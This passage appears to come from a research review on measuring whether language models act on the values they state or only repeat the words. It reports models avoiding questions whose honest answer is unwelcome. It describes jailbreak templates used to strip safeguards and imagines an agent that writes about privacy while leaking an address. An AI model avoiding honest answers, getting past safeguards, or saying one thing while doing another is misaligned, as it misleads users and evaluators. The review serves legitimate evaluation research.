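In one experiment relevant to honesty, models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 514. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If two questions were otherwise alike, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14 percent of the time, an effect of −310 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. The effect appeared in all 20 models, but its exact size is uncertain because the models themselves labelled the questions and agreed only moderately on the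 labels.

A model could tell every novelist the truth when it has to answer, yet avoid novelists whenever it has a choice. A test of honesty that assigns every question would miss this avoidance. Mutual information between values and responses also misses it, because the usual methods compute this measure for queries the researcher has picked.

These experiments also suggest a way to test a value that conflicts with what a model usually chooses. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. One could tell a model to value thoroughness and see whether it then picks the longer list to sort. A model that only repeats the value's words would praise thoroughness but still pick the shorter list.

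A test can also put the model under pressure from a user. Jiang and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in a jailbreak template, a text designed to make a model drop its safeguards, and report that PICACO's instruction led to less harmful answers than the methods they compared it with. But they used the same template while searching for the instruction, so the test shows resistance to an attack that the instruction was tuned against. A new attack would be a harder test.

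### When nobody names the value

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, built 4,941 requests for advice and rewrote them so that none mentions a value explicitly. A model first stated whether advice in each situation should encourage each of ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. It then wrote the advice, either directly or after four steps of reasoning.

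Their scoring separates repeating a value's words from acting on it better than PICACO's does. A judge model marks whether the advice encourages action in line with a value, discourages it, or only discusses the value neutrally. Neutral discussion counts the same as not mentioning the value, so a response that names benevolence without recommending anything benevolent gets no credit for encouraging it. The judge agreed fairly well with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

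The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values on the same 500 scenarios. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for encouraging, neutral and discouraging:

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

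Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models. In GPT-4o, values such as stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final advice. Reasoning that mentions a value is therefore weak evidence that the advice will follow that value, although the drops were small, at about 0.04.

The low scores partly reflect the measure, macro-F1. GPT-4o often said that it would encourage benevolence, yet its score for benevolence was close to random. Suppose a model encouraged benevolence in 95 percent of its statements and, independently, in 95 percent of its advice, and was neutral in the rest. Its statements and advice would match in about 90 percent of scenarios, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.33. On the study's other measure, GPT-4o's stated and expressed stances differed by an average of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since stances that don't match differ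 by at least 1, about two thirds or more of them matched.

The test also names the values. The scenarios don't mention them, but the prompts that asked for advice included definitions of all ten. A stricter version would leave out the definitions or, when testing a steered model, include only the value statement and use queries that don't hint at it.

### Long tasks with tools

Agents, models that use tools over many steps, can reveal values through what they do to files, accounts and records. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks for *Agent-ValueBench*, and ran 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than 60,000 times in total. Each task contains a conflict between two values, but the task description doesn't mention this conflict. Psychologists checked each task and its two reference solutions, one favouring each value.

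The researchers presented the same conflicts to four of the models both as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks. The models' value priorities differed clearly between the two formats. A multiple-choice test therefore can't replace one in which the model has to act on its choice.

Repeating a value's words should earn less credit in this benchmark because a judge scores specific behaviours, but it could still earn some. The judge scores what the agent focuses on and how it interprets the evidence, as well as what it does. An agent could get credit for the first two by writing about privacy in its notes while sharing someone's address. Reporting the scores for actions separately would reveal such cases.

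Skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for its work, shifted the agents' values more than changing the software that connects the model to its tools did. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that stating a value in the prompt changed the decisions of agents browsing the web. But whatever a page displayed most prominently still influenced the agents, which left a gap between the stated value and their actions. Both results are evidence that value statements change more than a model's wording.

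### Looking inside the model

A model can represent a value internally without reliably acting on it, so finding the value in its internal activity isn't enough. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) shows this for value in the sense of expected payoff, not moral value. In a grid game and a simulated online shop, a linear probe could read from the model's hidden states which available action was worth more, but the model didn't reliably choose that action. When the researchers altered the hidden states along directions associated with payoff, the model's preferences between actions shifted, more consistently in the later layers, and its behaviour improved.

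The same caution applies to moral values. A probe would almost certainly detect honesty in a model whose prompt contains the word, whether or not the model acts on it. To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, one has to change that part of the internal activity and see how the answer changes. If the novelist gets a different verdict, the representation helps to determine the advice, but if only the wording changes, it just helps the model repeat the value's words.

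### Measuring information and behaviour together

These tests would be most useful on models whose mutual information is already known. Fränken and colleagues report an information bound and win rates for the same models, but the win rates come from a judge comparing texts, and the models faced no agent tasks or choices that required giving something up. Seneque and colleagues' ENIGMA experiments come closer by pairing an information bound with TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness without naming it, but those models gave up nothing by answering truthfully. The studies of stated and acted values measure choices but not mutual information. None of these experiments measures both mutual information and endorsement, in the full sense, on the same models.

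Huang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions offer a practical way to test whether a model acts on a value or only repeats its words. If the four values are equally likely and a model's errors are spread evenly over the other options, 88.7 percent accuracy means that its choices carry 1.31 of a possible 2 bits of information about the named value. One could calculate this figure before and after SAMI training, using options that avoid the value's vocabulary, and compare it with the information in the model's written responses to the same situations. If training increased the information in the responses but not in the choices, the model would have learned to change how it words its answers without changing what it decides.
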